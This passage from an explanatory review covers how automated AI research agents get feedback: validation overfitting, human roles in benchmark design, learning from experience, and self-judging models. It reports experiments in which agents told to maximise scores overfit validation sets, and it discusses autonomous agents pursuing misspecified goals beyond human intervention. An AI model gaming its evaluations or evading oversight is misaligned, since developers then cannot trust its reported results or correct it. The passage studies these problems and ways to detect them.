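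The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 checks, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one. New agents working from 128-token summaries failed to reproduce any of these 38 results. They also failed in 6 of the 64 other cases, so the method gives some false alarms. A developer who suspects that an automated researcher has adapted to the test could use this method, though it might miss forms of overuse that are subtler than training on the test examples.

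The results are less reassuring for small validation sets. The sets in these experiments mostly had between 5,000 and 50,000 items, while a human-labeled set may have only 500. A developer with a small set can keep it reliable for longer by using it rarely, reporting only whether a new version is better, and keeping some items unused until the final decision.

### Who should supply the signal

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that people should stay involved at every stage of AI research, from choosing problems to analysing errors. They argue that this would be faster than building AI that improves itself alone, because people and AI systems currently have different strengths. It would also be safer, in their view, because an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal with nobody in a position to notice.

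Weston later tested part of this claim with Li, Jin and colleagues in the benchmark experiments. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the loop, scored 98.0 on a benchmark the agent designed without help, so the benchmark was too easy to be very useful. When a person described the aim in one sentence, Claude scored 83.1 on one benchmark and 90.7 on another. With detailed human instructions and a selection of source material, the scores fell to 65.9 and 84.4. The detailed condition changed both the instructions and the material, each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the unaided result comes from a single run. Li and colleagues expect the need for human help to change as models improve.

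In that experiment, people helped mainly by deciding what to measure, and a better judge of answers would not have replaced them. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey. Choosing a research direction partly involves verification, which stronger judges can improve, but somebody first has to decide what is worth evaluating.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, want AI agents to learn from the consequences of their actions. In their essay on an "era of experience", they propose that rewards come from the environment rather than from people who judge actions in advance. People judging in advance may reject a plan that would have worked, or approve one that sounds good and fails. Physics World reports Silver's argument that giving AI the knowledge people already have doesn't explain how it can learn to solve problems for itself. Both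 men now have companies that pursue the idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, writes that Silver's company hopes to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator.

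Keeta's experience shows a practical difficulty with this position. Customer satisfaction is a real consequence of the model's behaviour, but Jiang and colleagues decided against using it as the training reward. Most customers leave no rating, and the ratings come only at the end and depend partly on late couriers and cold food. An outside signal can be fully independent and still contain too little information about which decision was wrong. A board game avoids this because only the moves affect the result, and the program can play millions of games.

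Safety is the other main objection. Silver and Sutton concede, as Weston and Foerster point out, that learning from experience leaves people fewer chances to intervene. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts Silver and Sutton's forecast of more powerful agents that learn this way, but strongly disputes that anyone knows how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare. Measurements of the world can correct an agent's beliefs about what an action will do, but they don't determine which results people want.

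Zenil and colleagues don't think it matters much whether the correction comes from people. A system that runs its own experiments, reads instruments and submits proofs to a checker could still find out that it was wrong without human help. A large collection of human text may correct little if the model has already learned what it contains. In their view, the danger begins when a model's targets, evidence and judges all come from the same model family. They acknowledge that open-ended research is harder than games or proofs, because the system has to help design the tests that could prove it wrong.

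Weston and Foerster list the reliability of self-generated judgements as an open problem in their table of methods. Some researchers hope that a model's own judgement will be sufficient once it improves enough. The best-known case for this is *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which Weston co-authored, where the model became a better judge as it became a better writer. If that continued, the outside judge would eventually add little, and the loop could cover tasks that no person or program can check.

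Research on models that correct their own answers has mostly moved toward using outside feedback. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that language models largely can't correct their reasoning without such feedback, and sometimes make it worse. They report that almost every new system in their survey uses an external signal, such as a search result or a program's output. Unaided correction is still somewhat useful when the model can check its answer against explicit requirements, such as a word limit. Jiang and colleagues plan for future versions of CARE to have the model write its own corrections, while inspection and verification stay outside the model.

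Experiments can settle part of the disagreement. A developer could let a model judge itself over a long training run and use hidden human labels to track how often it accepts its own most common mistakes. If that rate kept falling without outside help, the case for self-judgement would be much stronger.
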